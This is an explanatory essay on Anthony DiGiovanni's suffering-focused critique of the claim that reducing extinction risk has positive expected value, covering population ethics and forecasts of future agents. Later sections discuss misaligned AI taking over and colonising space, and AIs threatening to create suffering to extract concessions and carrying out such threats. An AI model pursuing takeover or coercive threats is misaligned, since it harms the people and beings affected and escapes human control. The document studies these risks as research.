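# Anthony DiGiovanni's longtermist critique of "The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive"

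## The claim in dispute and the two essays

Extinction risk reduction is work that lowers the probability of human extinction from causes such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. The case for it is easy to make on behalf of people alive today. It is less clear for longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future are a primary moral concern. If humanity survives the next few centuries, its descendants may vastly outnumber everyone alive now. Their lives may be good or terrible, and they may make the lives of other beings terrible. So a longtermist has to ask whether a future with humans has a higher expected value than one without them. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An action can have positive expected value even if it will probably turn out badly, provided the good outcomes are good enough.

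Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz published *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* on 9 December 2018 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Anthony DiGiovanni replied there in 2021. He had been a summer research fellow in 2020 at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British research charity, and later joined its staff, where he is now a research lead. An earlier version of its *Team* page describes his research as the study of how AI agents might fail to cooperate. He calls himself "a suffering-focused AI safety researcher".

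### The 2018 argument

Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that what happens over the coming billions of years matters morally, and that we should aim to satisfy our reflected preferences, those we would hold after idealised moral reflection. The core of their argument also assumes an axiology (a theory of which states of the world are better than others) in which a world's value is the total welfare of its sentient beings, so adding a life improves the world if that life is good and worsens it if it is bad.

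Views differ on how to weigh suffering against happiness. On the symmetric total view, the two count equally. On a suffering-focused view, some or all suffering counts for more, and on strong versions no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz want their framework to cover both views, and they acknowledge that the choice between them has a large effect on the expected value of reducing extinction risk.

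"The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive" first argues that, because the reachable universe is so large, nearly all expected future beings live in scenarios where our descendants settle beyond Earth. Nearly all expected value and disvalue therefore lies in those scenarios too. The paper then uses "a future with humanity" to mean space colonisation, and covers an Earthbound humanity in an appendix.

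The simplest way to estimate the value of such a future is to scale up the present. For every human today, there are three or four farmed land animals, about thirteen farmed fish, some ten thousand wild vertebrates, and between a hundred million and ten billion insects and spiders. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these ratios to fall. They judge the average human life to be positive and the average life on a factory farm to be negative. They find the value of wild animals' lives very unclear but potentially negative, since most individuals of the small, fast-breeding species die painfully after very short lives.

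The total then depends on how much an insect counts against a person. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz weight each being by its number of neurons, their model gives colonisation a positive value, because happy humans dominate the total. When they weight by the square root of that number, the value turns negative, because suffering wild animals dominate. A being with a million times as many neurons as an insect counts for a million insects under the first weighting but only a thousand under the second. Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that the sign could also flip with different guesses about the welfare of humans and insects, their future numbers, or the chance that humanity eventually improves the lives of wild animals. The model leaves out digital minds. DiGiovanni spends little time on it, since both sides agree that the present is a poor guide to the far future.

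The argument that carries more weight concerns what future agents will want. Brauner and Grosse-Holz look at "other-regarding" preferences, which are preferences about the world that don't depend on any effect on the agent who holds them. They compare those of future agents with our own reflected preferences and place them on a spectrum:

- *Parallel* preferences match ours.
- *Orthogonal* preferences ignore what we care about and attach value to things we regard as neutral.
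- *Anti-parallel* preferences put value exactly where we see disvalue.

If future agents care about moral reflection, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect their conclusions to lean towards parallel, because they will probably be more intelligent and knowledgeable than we are, with better philosophy to draw on and more time to think. If future agents don't care about it, if their values drift at random, or if humanity loses control to a misaligned AI (a powerful AI system whose goals are not those its makers intended), the resulting preferences could land almost anywhere. The space of possible preferences is so vast that it would be a strange coincidence if they were the exact opposite of ours. The stock example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and has no particular aversion to flourishing life.

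In a future with parallel preferences, agents spend a great many resources on producing what we value. In an indifferent future, they spend most of their resources on things that mean nothing to us and very little on producing what we disvalue. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect the good futures to be further above zero in value than the bad ones are below it, and they expect the sum to be positive without assuming that most futures are good.

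Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge a gap in this argument. Indifferent agents can do enormous harm without wanting to. People built factory farms to get meat, not to hurt animals, and several of the most discussed s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) would also be side effects. The argument therefore depends not only on anti-parallel preferences being rare, but also on the side effects staying small next to the value that well-disposed agents deliberately create. Brauner and Grosse-Holz support this second claim with plausibility arguments, not measurements. They conclude, with suitable moderation, that colonisation looks positive on "the majority, but not overwhelming majority" of welfarist views.

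Brauner and Grosse-Holz see some value, though only a modest amount, in leaving the decision about colonising space to our descendants. If our descendants turn out wiser than us and conclude that colonisation would be bad, they can stay at home, whereas extinction would permanently remove that choice. But to use this option, future agents would need good values, a good grasp of what colonisation would bring, and enough selflessness and coordination to hold every party back. Agents like that would probably have colonised space fairly decently anyway. Colonisation most needs stopping when the agents are indifferent or malicious, and those agents won't stop. A footnote illustrates this problem using made-up values for colonisation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use "disvalue-focused" as a broader term for views on which preventing bad things matters much more than creating good ones.

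| The view we would hold after reflection | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Disvalue-focused | −100 | −10 (0 if they can decline to colonise) |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

Each row and each column has a probability of one half. If rows and columns are independent, the expected value is −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it. The option adds 2.5 to the expected value and leaves the −100 unchanged.

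In a separate model, "The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive" assumes that the value of the future has a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, and finds an option value of 0.07. That is about a third of the roughly 0.22 that agents would add if they foresaw and declined every bad colonisation, assuming the future's value is normally distributed. DiGiovanni agrees that option value adds little to the case for reducing extinction risk.

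Brauner and Grosse-Holz then drop the calculation's earlier assumption that a universe without humans is empty and worth zero. Another species might evolve a civilisation on Earth, or extraterrestrials might settle our region of space, and either would probably share fewer of our values than our own descendants would. The universe may also already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. These possibilities matter most to people who are pessimistic about human colonisation, because they make extinction look worse than zero. Work against extinction also tends to prevent lesser catastrophes and build international coordination, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz count as long-term benefits in their own right.

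### How far the claim reaches

The wording of the 2018 claim varies in strength. The title uses "positive", while the heading of the conclusion uses "robustly positive". According to the abstract, reducing extinction risk seems positive on most consequentialist views, ranging from neutral on some to extremely positive on others. To test how robust the claim is, Brauner and Grosse-Holz construct the most sceptical moral view they can, one that is strongly disvalue-focused, unlikely to change on reflection, and at odds with what most of humanity would want on reflection. They concede that on this view, targeted work against extinction probably looks "somewhat unexciting or neutral, with high uncertainty". This falls well short of a recommendation and fits the abstract better than the heading.

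The same heading restricts the claim to extinction "from non-AI causes". They don't say why. One likely reason is that misaligned AI is more apt to cause extinction than to cause a lesser catastrophe, so the argument from lesser catastrophes doesn't apply to it.

AI still appears throughout the calculation, in two different roles. A footnote defines post-human colonisation as any colonisation that originates from a human civilisation, including colonisation by a superintelligence that has escaped human control. On that definition, an AI takeover is one way survival might go. In part 2.1, however, Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss a misaligned AI that wipes out humanity and spreads through space, and they class it with extraterrestrials as an alternative to human colonisation.

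Each treatment makes sense for a different kind of work. Preventing a pandemic helps humanity survive, but humanity may later lose control of its AI, so terrible AI-run futures count against this work. AI alignment work tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It replaces an AI-run future with a human-run one, so the same terrible futures count in its favour.

A pessimist can think it bad to prevent extinction by pandemic but good to prevent an AI takeover. To use invented numbers, suppose the pessimist values human-run colonisation at −10, AI-run colonisation at −30 and an empty universe at 0, and thinks that a humanity saved from a pandemic is equally likely to end up with either kind of colonisation. Preventing the pandemic is then worth −20, while replacing an AI takeover with human control is worth +20. Brauner and Grosse-Holz draw a similar distinction without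 numbers. They think that reducing the risk of extinction by misaligned AI is probably good even on their most sceptical moral view.

Restricting the claim to non-AI causes therefore excludes work on AI, which is the easiest work to defend to a pessimist. It also means that a hopeful estimate of human-run futures cannot be used as the value of surviving a pandemic, because that value is an average that includes AI-run futures too.

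### What DiGiovanni claims

DiGiovanni argues that the expected value of extinction risk reduction is not robustly positive, though he does not claim that it is negative. He concludes from this lack of robustness that other longtermist work looks more promising, in particular reducing s-risks and improving the course of the future if humanity survives.

DiGiovanni makes a moral argument and an empirical one. He considers strongly suffering-focused views a serious option, partly because the symmetric total view leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which enough barely worthwhile lives can outweigh a vast population in pure agony. He also thinks Brauner and Grosse-Holz are too hopeful about what our descendants would do.

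DiGiovanni accepts much of the 2018 framework, including the importance of the far future, the appeal to reflected preferences and a broadly welfarist, consequentialist approach. He disagrees about axiology, and his reading of his opponents here is a little narrow. He infers that they assume the symmetric total view from their suggestion that human welfare is positive because most people feel more positive than negative emotions. That is a fair reading of the passage, but they immediately add that the average life might not be worth living if the worst-off suffer intensely enough, and they return to disvalue-focused views throughout.

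His largest concession is that Brauner and Grosse-Holz are probably right on utilitarian views that have a single source of value, such as happiness, and do not give suffering *much* more weight than happiness. These include classical utilitarianism and views that give suffering slightly more weight. The concession does not cover someone who believes that a really good life needs freedom, knowledge and love together, even if they give suffering no special weight, because he thinks value of that kind is much harder to produce than disvalue. A convinced classical utilitarian has little reason to change sides unless the critique makes them less sure of classical utilitarianism.

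If the sign is in doubt, and on some views negative, does it follow that anyone should try to make extinction *more* likely? DiGiovanni says no, and gives four reasons:

- Disruptive or violent action would badly tarnish the cause of reducing suffering, and so would backfire even for someone who thinks extinction good in principle.
- Altruists have strong reasons to cooperate with people whose values differ from theirs.
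- Deliberate attempts to raise extinction risk could also raise the risk of catastrophes that humanity survives.
- Moral uncertainty and common-sense rules of thumb both weigh against such extreme actions.

The first of these doesn't depend on thinking that human survival is good, so it applies even to the people who most need persuading. DiGiovanni also notes that deliberately raising extinction risk is strongly objectionable under most duty-based moral theories. He defends only an omission, arguing that a longtermist may leave extinction risk to others and work on something else.

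## Whether happiness can outweigh extreme suffering

Suppose that of every million future lives, 999,990 are good, at +10 each, and ten are lives of agony, at −1,000 each. On the symmetric total view, the million lives are worth 9,999,900 − 10,000 = 9,989,900, and the total could stay positive even if the forecast were badly wrong. But if extreme suffering has lexical priority, any amount of it counts for more than any amount of happiness. The ten lives of agony then outweigh all the good lives, even if the good lives were made ten times better. The only remaining question is whether a future without humans would contain even more agony.

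DiGiovanni expects a future roughly like this, with astronomically many miserable lives and many more that are neutral or happy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also acknowledge that, on views that focus heavily on disvalue, space colonisation may be undesirable even if the ratio of value to disvalue becomes much better than today's, because it multiplies the total amount of disvalue.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

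Population ethicists have long debated the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. DiGiovanni's moral argument centers on a harsher version, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described in 2003.

Suppose world A has 1,000 people at +100 each, none of whom ever suffers. World B has 10,000 people whose lives are nothing but agony, at −100 each, and 1,200,000 people whose lives contain no suffering and a little pleasure, at +1 each. World A totals 100,000, and world B totals 1,200,000 − 1,000,000 = 200,000, so world B is better on the symmetric total view.

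Enough mildly pleasant lives can still outweigh extreme suffering even if we make the obvious fix of giving suffering more weight, as long as that weight is finite.

| Weight on suffering | Weighted agony in world B | Mildly pleasant lives needed for B to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1,000,000 | more than 1,100,000 |
| 10 | −10,000,000 | more than 10,100,000 |
| 1,000 | −1,000,000,000 | more than 1,000,100,000 |

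If suffering has a weight of X, the crowd must exceed 100,000 + 1,000,000X. DiGiovanni concludes that moderately suffering-focused views don't solve the problem. He also doesn't think replacing happiness with another good helps. World B looks no better if the crowd has a trace of beauty, knowledge or virtue instead of pleasure.

### The Perfection Dominance Principle

DiGiovanni turns the discomfort with world B into the Perfection Dominance Principle. According to this principle, a world where nobody experiences anything bad and everyone experiences an enormous amount of good is no worse than any world containing a great many beings who experience only terrible suffering, whatever else that other world contains. The principle requires only that this hold for some finite level of good and some finite level of suffering.

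The *Strong* version drops the word "only", so the sufferers may also experience happiness, even slightly more of it than suffering. The *Stronger* version also drops the requirement that any single being suffers terribly, so the suffering may consist of a vast number of pinpricks, one per being. A view that violates the basic principle also violates the other two.

| View | Basic | Strong | Stronger |
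|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric total view | violates | violates | violates |
| Suffering counts more, by a finite factor | violates | violates | violates |
| No happiness outweighs extreme suffering, but happiness can outweigh mild suffering | satisfies | satisfies | violates |
| No happiness outweighs any suffering | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies |

Someone who accepts the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion can still object to world B. In Parfit's original version, the people with barely good lives never suffer, so the basic principle gives no reason to reject the conclusion.

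DiGiovanni's reason for going beyond the basic principle comes from reductionism about personal identity, the view that a person is just a series of connected experiences. If that is right, it is hard to see why a being's agony should matter less because the same being feels some bliss on another day. A reductionist who accepts the basic principle therefore has reason to accept the Strong principle too.

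If the boundaries between beings don't matter, the same reasoning seems to imply that it doesn't matter whether suffering is concentrated in one being or spread across billions as pinpricks. Yet few people would give up a paradise to avoid pinpricks. DiGiovanni replies that thinly spread value is a problem for every view on which enough small things outweigh a large one. The symmetric total view, for instance, implies that enough brief moments of the slightest pleasure can make up for any number of tortured people. His more constructive reply is to make priority depend on intensity. On this view, shown in the third row of the table, happiness can outweigh pinpricks, but neither happiness nor relief from pinpricks can outweigh pain beyond some intensity.

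### What lexical priority requires

Population ethicists often link doubts about creating happy people to *person-affecting* views, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Those views have well-known problems, including that some violate transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. DiGiovanni's proposal keeps transitivity and is still a total view, since it counts everyone who would exist, including people who would not otherwise exist. It differs from the symmetric total view only in denying that suffering and happiness can be measured on a single scale on which enough happiness can always outweigh suffering.

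One can believe that happiness is good and still hold that it cannot outweigh extreme suffering. Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes the philosopher Clark Wolf's view that happiness has positive value but pleasures and pains do not cancel out.

Lexical priority for extreme suffering is easy to formalize. Each world has two numbers, the amount of extreme suffering and the balance of everything else. The world with less extreme suffering is better, and the second number only breaks ties. Both numbers are still sums across people, and more happiness is still better when extreme suffering is equal. This view is not ruled out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which shows that preferences meeting certain conditions fit on a single numerical scale. One of those conditions is continuity, which requires that if A is better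 than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A defender of lexical priority rejects continuity when C contains extreme suffering, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Coherence is a low bar, of course. Andreas Mogensen, in *The weight of suffering* (2022), offers a positive argument that doesn't start from the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It has two main premises, along with some structural ones:

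- Some number of terrible lives is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad.
- However many good lives we add to a population, adding enough bad lives alongside them makes the outcome worse overall.

By the second premise, enough slightly bad lives would outweigh any population of good lives. By the first, a fixed number of terrible lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Those terrible lives would therefore outweigh any population of good lives, whatever its size and quality. A defender of the symmetric total view has to reject the first premise and say that enough mild misery is worse than any given quantity of torture. Many utilitarians do say that, but it counts against their view, and Mogensen leaves open whether to accept it or his own conclusion.

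A more personal test is to imagine having to live through all the lives in question. Would a perfectly informed, perfectly selfish person accept seventy years of the worst possible torture in exchange for any length of bliss afterwards? Many people feel sure they would refuse. Even *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a critical essay, starts from that intuition. But the refusal is only evidence of what people want, and someone who refuses may be unable to picture a billion years of bliss.

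### Small steps and tiny risks

The best-known attack on this family of views is Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). Ord points out that strict versions can favour an outcome that is worse for everyone. Suppose everybody could have either a joyful life with some pain or a drab life with slightly less pain. If no happiness outweighs any suffering, the drab lives are better, even though each person would be better off with the joyful one. DiGiovanni's version avoids this result for ordinary pain but not for extreme pain. The two sides disagree about whether a life containing extreme pain can be better for the person living it.

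Ord also raises a problem with the threshold. Suppose pains are graded from 1 to 100, and happiness can make up for an hour at level 60 but not for an hour at level 61. A good world containing one hour at level 60 must then be better than a world containing one hour at level 61 and a billion times as much happiness. This is so even if the extra happiness comes from saving people who would have died young, and even though the victim would barely notice the difference between the two hours.

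A defender of the threshold can say that the amount of happiness needed to outweigh suffering rises gradually as the suffering gets more intense. An hour of suffering at level 40 might require a year of happiness, an hour at 55 a million happy lives, and an hour at 60 more happy lives than the universe could hold. The step to "no amount" then looks less abrupt, and the threshold hardly matters in practice. But the theory still includes the threshold, which causes problems when some suffering has to be weighed against other suffering.

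Suppose that one world contains seventy years of torture above the threshold and two trillion happy lives. Another contains the same torture, but an hour shorter, and two trillion lives of pain just below the threshold. Under lexical priority, the second world is better. This is perhaps the most damaging case, because it provokes the same revulsion as the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Lowering the threshold makes the two trillion lives less bad, but it also gives priority to so many ordinary pains that the view comes closer to the strict version Ord criticised.

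DiGiovanni replies that arguments by small steps prove too much. A similar argument leads from sensible gambling to what philosophers call fanaticism. Someone who repeatedly accepts a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize ends up preferring a minuscule chance of something immense to a near-certainty of something excellent. Anyone who refuses to go that far has to reject one of the steps, so rejecting a step can't be absurd in itself.

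The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2021), in *A dilemma for lexical and Archimedean views in population axiology*, also finds problems with both kinds of view. Lexical views imply either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse ones, or that a great many populations can't be ranked against each other. Thornley argues that Archimedean views, on which enough of a smaller good always outweighs a larger one, face an analogous dilemma.

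Small probabilities make the difficulty greater. If extreme suffering has lexical priority, a mediocre world is better than a near-utopia with a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of a single moment of extreme suffering. On this view, someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream should first work out which flavour carries the smaller risk of extreme suffering, and may consider taste only if the risks are exactly equal.

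DiGiovanni answers that tiny chances can dominate the symmetric view's verdicts too. In his example, a perfect world is worth +10<sup>6</sup>, and a world of pure agony is worth −10<sup>6</sup> apart from a one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of a brief, stupendous joy. If the joy is worth more than 2 × 10<sup>106</sup>, the world of agony has the higher expected value. This is a fair reply, and DiGiovanni notes that his example matters less in practice than the Very Repugnant Conclusion. But the example needs an absurdly large joy, whereas nearly every real action slightly changes somebody's risk of extreme suffering, so tiny probabilities cause problems for lexical priority far more often.

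### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Arrhenius has proved six theorems, each of which takes a handful of attractive conditions and shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy them all. DiGiovanni uses the third to argue that nobody should be very confident in this area. Two of its conditions matter most here:

- *Weak Quality Addition* rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For some number of terrible lives, adding enough excellent lives to a population is at least as good as adding the terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones.
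- *Non-Extreme Priority* limits how much one person's loss can matter. Making one person slightly worse off is acceptable if enough other people have excellent lives instead of barely good ones.

The symmetric total view violates the first condition, and DiGiovanni would give up the second.

A reader of his essay pointed out that he may not have to. The theorems assume Finite Fine-Grainedness, which holds that a finite number of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. Thornley explains in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* how lexical views escape the theorems by denying this assumption. He borrows a story from Roger Crisp in which a soul may choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. The oyster's life is mildly pleasant and can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day improves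 the oyster's life a little, but many people think that no number of days makes it as good as Haydn's.

Thornley models this by giving each life two numbers, one for higher goods such as autonomy and love and one for lower goods such as sensual pleasure. The number for higher goods always takes priority in a comparison. A slight improvement changes only the number for lower goods, so no series of slight improvements can turn an oyster's life into Haydn's. The resulting view, Lexical Totalism, satisfies every condition in four of the six theorems. It violates Inequality Aversion, a condition in the second and third, but Arrhenius's defence of that condition relies on Finite Fine-Grainedness.

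This helps DiGiovanni less than it first seems to, because higher goods can outweigh higher bads in Lexical Totalism. If the numbers from worlds A and B count higher goods and bads, so that the 1,200,000 lives each contain one unit of a higher good, world B wins again by 200,000 to 100,000. The example no longer relies on dull lives, but the Perfection Dominance Principle still fails. DiGiovanni needs a more asymmetric view, in which extreme suffering has no positive counterpart.

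Thornley then rules out this escape by introducing risk. No real action produces one population for certain, so in practice we have to rank prospects, which are sets of possible populations with a probability attached to each. He replaces one person's loss of welfare with a tiny increase in the risk of that loss, perhaps as small as 10<sup>−100</sup>. He imagines a coin with that chance of landing heads. Someone who had flipped it a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang would still have had less than one chance in 10<sup>73</sup> of seeing a single head.

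Surely enough excellent lives can make up for such a small risk of the loss. But if they can make up for one small increase in risk, they can make up for further increases until the loss is certain. By transitivity, enough excellent lives then make up for the loss itself, which defenders of lexical priority deny. Thornley concludes that every ranking of prospects has at least one counterintuitive implication. His result shows that lexical views can't satisfy everyone's intuitions at once, but it doesn't single them out for rejection, so DiGiovanni's case for uncertainty still holds.

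### Which intuitions to trust

Both sides rely heavily on intuition, and each has an explanation for why the other's intuitions are misleading. Critics of suffering-focused views appeal to scope neglect, the tendency to feel much the same about a thousand and a billion. Perhaps no amount of happiness seems enough to outweigh extreme suffering because nobody can imagine such large amounts.

DiGiovanni counters with a list of biases in favour of existence:

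- Evolution favours creatures that find life worth living, whether or not it is.
- In everyday life pleasures often distract from pain or relieve it, so people may mistake that usefulness for a power to cancel suffering.
- Gloomy views carry social costs, and few people want to conclude that their parents harmed them by having them.
- A calm life without either suffering or great joy looks dull from outside, though the person living it lacks nothing.
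- People tend to favour the status quo, and humanity already exists. If it didn't, they might not think it wrong to leave it uncreated.

DiGiovanni concedes that some biases favour his side. Humans have so far known deeper suffering than joy, so they may underrate the happiness that future technology could bring. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give an evolutionary reason for this imbalance. One deadly injury can reduce an animal's reproductive success far more than any single good event can increase it, so evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure. That pressure wouldn't apply to designed minds. This is a good reason to doubt a fixed exchange rate based on human experience, but it has less force against lexical priority, which doesn't depend on pain being stronger than pleasure.

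DiGiovanni makes a sharper argument against hedonists, who believe that only happiness and suffering matter in themselves. Hedonists already think most people are wrong to value knowledge or beauty for its own sake, because these things are good only when they make lives happier. A strongly suffering-focused thinker similarly believes that happiness is good only because it keeps suffering away. Hedonists can't dismiss this view just by reporting that happiness seems good in itself, since lovers of beauty say the same of beauty. Hedonists can still argue that the two cases differ, and DiGiovanni calls the point "not decisive".

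These explanations weaken intuitions on both sides, including the intuition behind the Perfection Dominance Principle. They don't show that either side is wrong.

### Complex value and simple disvalue

DiGiovanni's other argument is for readers who give suffering no special weight but think that value is complex and depends on a combination of goods. In their view, a future with only some of those goods is far less valuable than one with all of them. Many of them would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience its user wants, because they want more from life than experiences.

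Suffering doesn't seem to need such a combination. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who compares a world of intense, mindless pleasure with one of intense physical pain. The first may be better than nothing but isn't very good, while the second is "vastly worse than nothing". Loneliness or humiliation can make pain worse, but intense pain is very bad even without them.

If a very good future needs ten independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, all ten will be met only about 11% of the time. Most futures would then lack much of what makes a future good, and many could still contain plenty of suffering. Complex value may also take far more resources to produce, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, so even well-meaning agents would get less of it from a given amount.

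This bears directly on Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim that good futures are further above zero than bad ones are below it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of futures are excellent, each worth +100, and 90% are flawed, each containing 12 units of simple suffering and 10 of simple pleasure. Each flawed future is then worth −2, and the expected value is (0.1 × 100) + (0.9 × −2) = +8.2.

For someone who cares only about complex value, the simple pleasure counts for nothing but the simple suffering still counts, so each flawed future is worth −12 and the expected value falls to 10 − 10.8 = −0.8. The futures are the same, and suffering has received no extra weight. If complex value takes so many resources to create that the excellent futures reach only +50, the total drops to −5.8. DiGiovanni accepts that the sum could still be positive if the rare excellent futures are good enough. With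 these numbers, they would need to exceed +108.

He also states the argument's main limit in a footnote. Many people who think value is complex would still accept that simple pleasure can cancel simple pain, even if they consider a future of simple pleasure a great waste. For them, the flawed futures stay at −2, and the expected value is positive even when the excellent futures are worth only +50.

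## What the future would hold with humans and without them

The calculations so far took the amounts of future happiness and suffering as given. DiGiovanni also disagrees with Brauner and Grosse-Holz about the forecasts behind those amounts, both for a future with humans and for one without them.

### What our descendants would want

The 2018 case for optimism rests on the expectation that future agents will have better conditions for moral reflection. DiGiovanni agrees that they probably will, but he thinks this supports only the conclusion that they would use advanced technology better than we would. If we would produce a future worth −50 and wiser descendants would produce one worth −20, their future would be better than ours but still worse than an empty universe, which is worth 0.

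Their reflection might also go wrong in a predictable way, because any civilisation that survives and spreads probably has values that favour surviving and spreading. DiGiovanni therefore expects the biases in favour of existence to persist. He quotes Sotala and Gloor (2017), who argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that evolution and strategic competition may push civilisation in effectively random directions, and that random changes are likely to be bad for what humans value.

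In an appendix, Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss which values competition would select for, borrowing an argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Agents who plan far ahead will gather power because it helps with almost any goal. Competition would then reward patience rather than selfishness, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect patient agents to be more altruistic. DiGiovanni doubts the link between patience and altruism. An AI that wants paperclips can be perfectly patient, and so can a sadist or a dictator who has found a way to live indefinitely. He grants that people today who care about the distant future tend to be altruists. Competition might also end if a single power took control of the future, and the outcome would then depend on that power's values.

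Selection favours a future with a lot of life in it, which is worrying mainly for people who think more life brings too much suffering. None of this makes a cruel future especially likely.

Powerless beings may matter most, because they could far outnumber those with power. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider farmed animals, insects spread to other planets, and above all digital minds that their makers use for work, experiments or entertainment. They think even a little concern for such minds could prevent much of their suffering, since their makers could probably avoid most of it without losing much productivity. They also expect some agents to create minds purely so that those minds can be happy. Such a mind could contain far more welfare per unit of resources than one designed to work.

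Suppose, with invented numbers, that future agents spend 10 units of resources on blissful minds, at a value of +100 per unit, and 500 units on digital workers, at an average of −1 per unit. The total is 1,000 − 500 = +500, so the bliss they create deliberately outweighs the harm they do through carelessness, even though they spend far less on it. But if some of the workers suffer terribly, then on a strongly suffering-focused view the bliss can't make up for it. And if the workers average −3, the total is −500 even on the symmetric view.

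DiGiovanni thinks factory farming is a reason to expect a lot of careless harm. Someone in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong. Digital minds are even harder for people to empathize with than animals are, and people may treat them poorly for a mild convenience. Brauner and Grosse-Holz can point to the long decline in human cruelty and violence, and DiGiovanni concedes that it may be too early to extrapolate from present attitudes. Still, factory farming is probably the closest precedent for digital workers, since farmed animals are also created for use and cannot bargain.

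### Whether advanced agents would cooperate

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect powerful agents to get along fairly well. War wastes resources, so compromise usually benefits everyone, even agents who care nothing for each other. They add that a civilisation that has survived long enough to settle space has presumably also learned to coordinate. They acknowledge that someone might create suffering minds to blackmail an altruist, but they expect this to use few resources because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone.

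DiGiovanni replies in two sentences, which is very brief given how much may depend on the point. He refers to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on AI conflict and notes that game theory can explain why rational actors forgo massive gains from trade, but he doesn't describe any of the explanations. In the agenda's preface, the Center suggests that strategic threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. An AI that wants territory has no interest in suffering for its own sake, but it can threaten to create suffering unless an altruistic rival gives way. If the rival refuses, the AI may carry out the threat so that others take its next one seriously.

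DiGiovanni returned to the subject a year later in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni 2022), which discusses conflict between AGIs, AI systems with general abilities. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a post in that series, Clifton defines costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for every party than some other available outcome, and explains why rational agents might still reach it.

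One cause is private information. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever wins. B is equally likely to be weak, with a 20% chance of winning, or strong, with a 60% chance, and only B knows which. A weak B expects a net gain of 10 from a war, and a strong B expects 50.

| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
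| 51 | B accepts, A keeps 49 | B accepts, A keeps 49 | 49 |
| 11 | B accepts, A keeps 89 | War, A expects 30 | 59.5 |

A does better on average with the low offer, so half the time there is a war. In that war A expects 30 and B expects 50, although both would have preferred to split the territory 40 to 60. B can't avoid the war just by announcing its strength, because a weak B would make the same announcement. To prove its strength, B might have to reveal secrets that A could then exploit.

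Agents may also be unable to commit to peace. If B will soon be much stronger, A may attack now, because B cannot credibly promise not to use that strength against A later. A lottery over an indivisible prize has the same problem, since the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something binds them to it.

A third problem remains even if agents can commit perfectly. If A and B each commit to demanding 60% of the territory before learning what the other has done, their demands are incompatible and both must carry out the punishment they threatened. Some agents might also value harming others for its own sake. Clifton notes that training could encourage spite if it selects the AIs that do best *relative* to their rivals, because hurting a rival then improves an AI's ranking.

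Advanced AIs would have remedies that human governments lack. They could let rivals inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor designed to honour a treaty. Clifton argues that this might not be enough, because AIs may become able to start destructive wars before they can make themselves transparent, and an AI that stops to redesign itself may fall behind its rivals. Very complex civilisations may also be too hard to verify. Being better able to make commitments could make things worse by encouraging agents to commit to more threats. One proposed safeguard is a *surrogate goal*, which makes an AI respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as if it were a threat against what the AI really values. A rival could then threaten to do the harmless thing instead, and little would be lost if it carried out the threat.

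These mechanisms show that intelligence doesn't guarantee peace. They don't establish how often conflict would happen, so they don't refute the 2018 paper's prediction that agents will *usually* cooperate. But on a suffering-focused view, a few threats carried out on a large scale would be enough to make the future look terrible.

In a comment on DiGiovanni's essay, Michael St. Jules pointed out that our descendants might meet an expansionist alien civilisation with no moral objection to torture. The aliens could threaten torture on an astronomical scale to gain territory, or the two civilisations could fight a very long war. Human survival would then add a conflict that wouldn't have happened if the aliens had found space empty.

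### Wild animals

DiGiovanni considers wild animal suffering one of the strongest reasons for a suffering-focused person to favour human survival. If humans went extinct, wild animals could go on starving and falling ill for hundreds of millions of years. Humans could prevent much of this if they improved animals' lives with biotechnology and didn't spread wildlife into space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that humanity's main effect on wild animals so far has been to reduce their numbers by destroying habitat.

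But DiGiovanni doubts that humans will help wild animals by default. Factory farming might end once avoiding meat becomes the easiest option, whereas reducing suffering in nature would take a large coordinated effort. Many people, including many ethical vegans, object to intervening in nature at all. Governments may also want wild land to absorb carbon. If the aim is only to look after wildlife, AI systems that cannot suffer might be able to do it instead of humans, though humans may have to survive long enough to build them.

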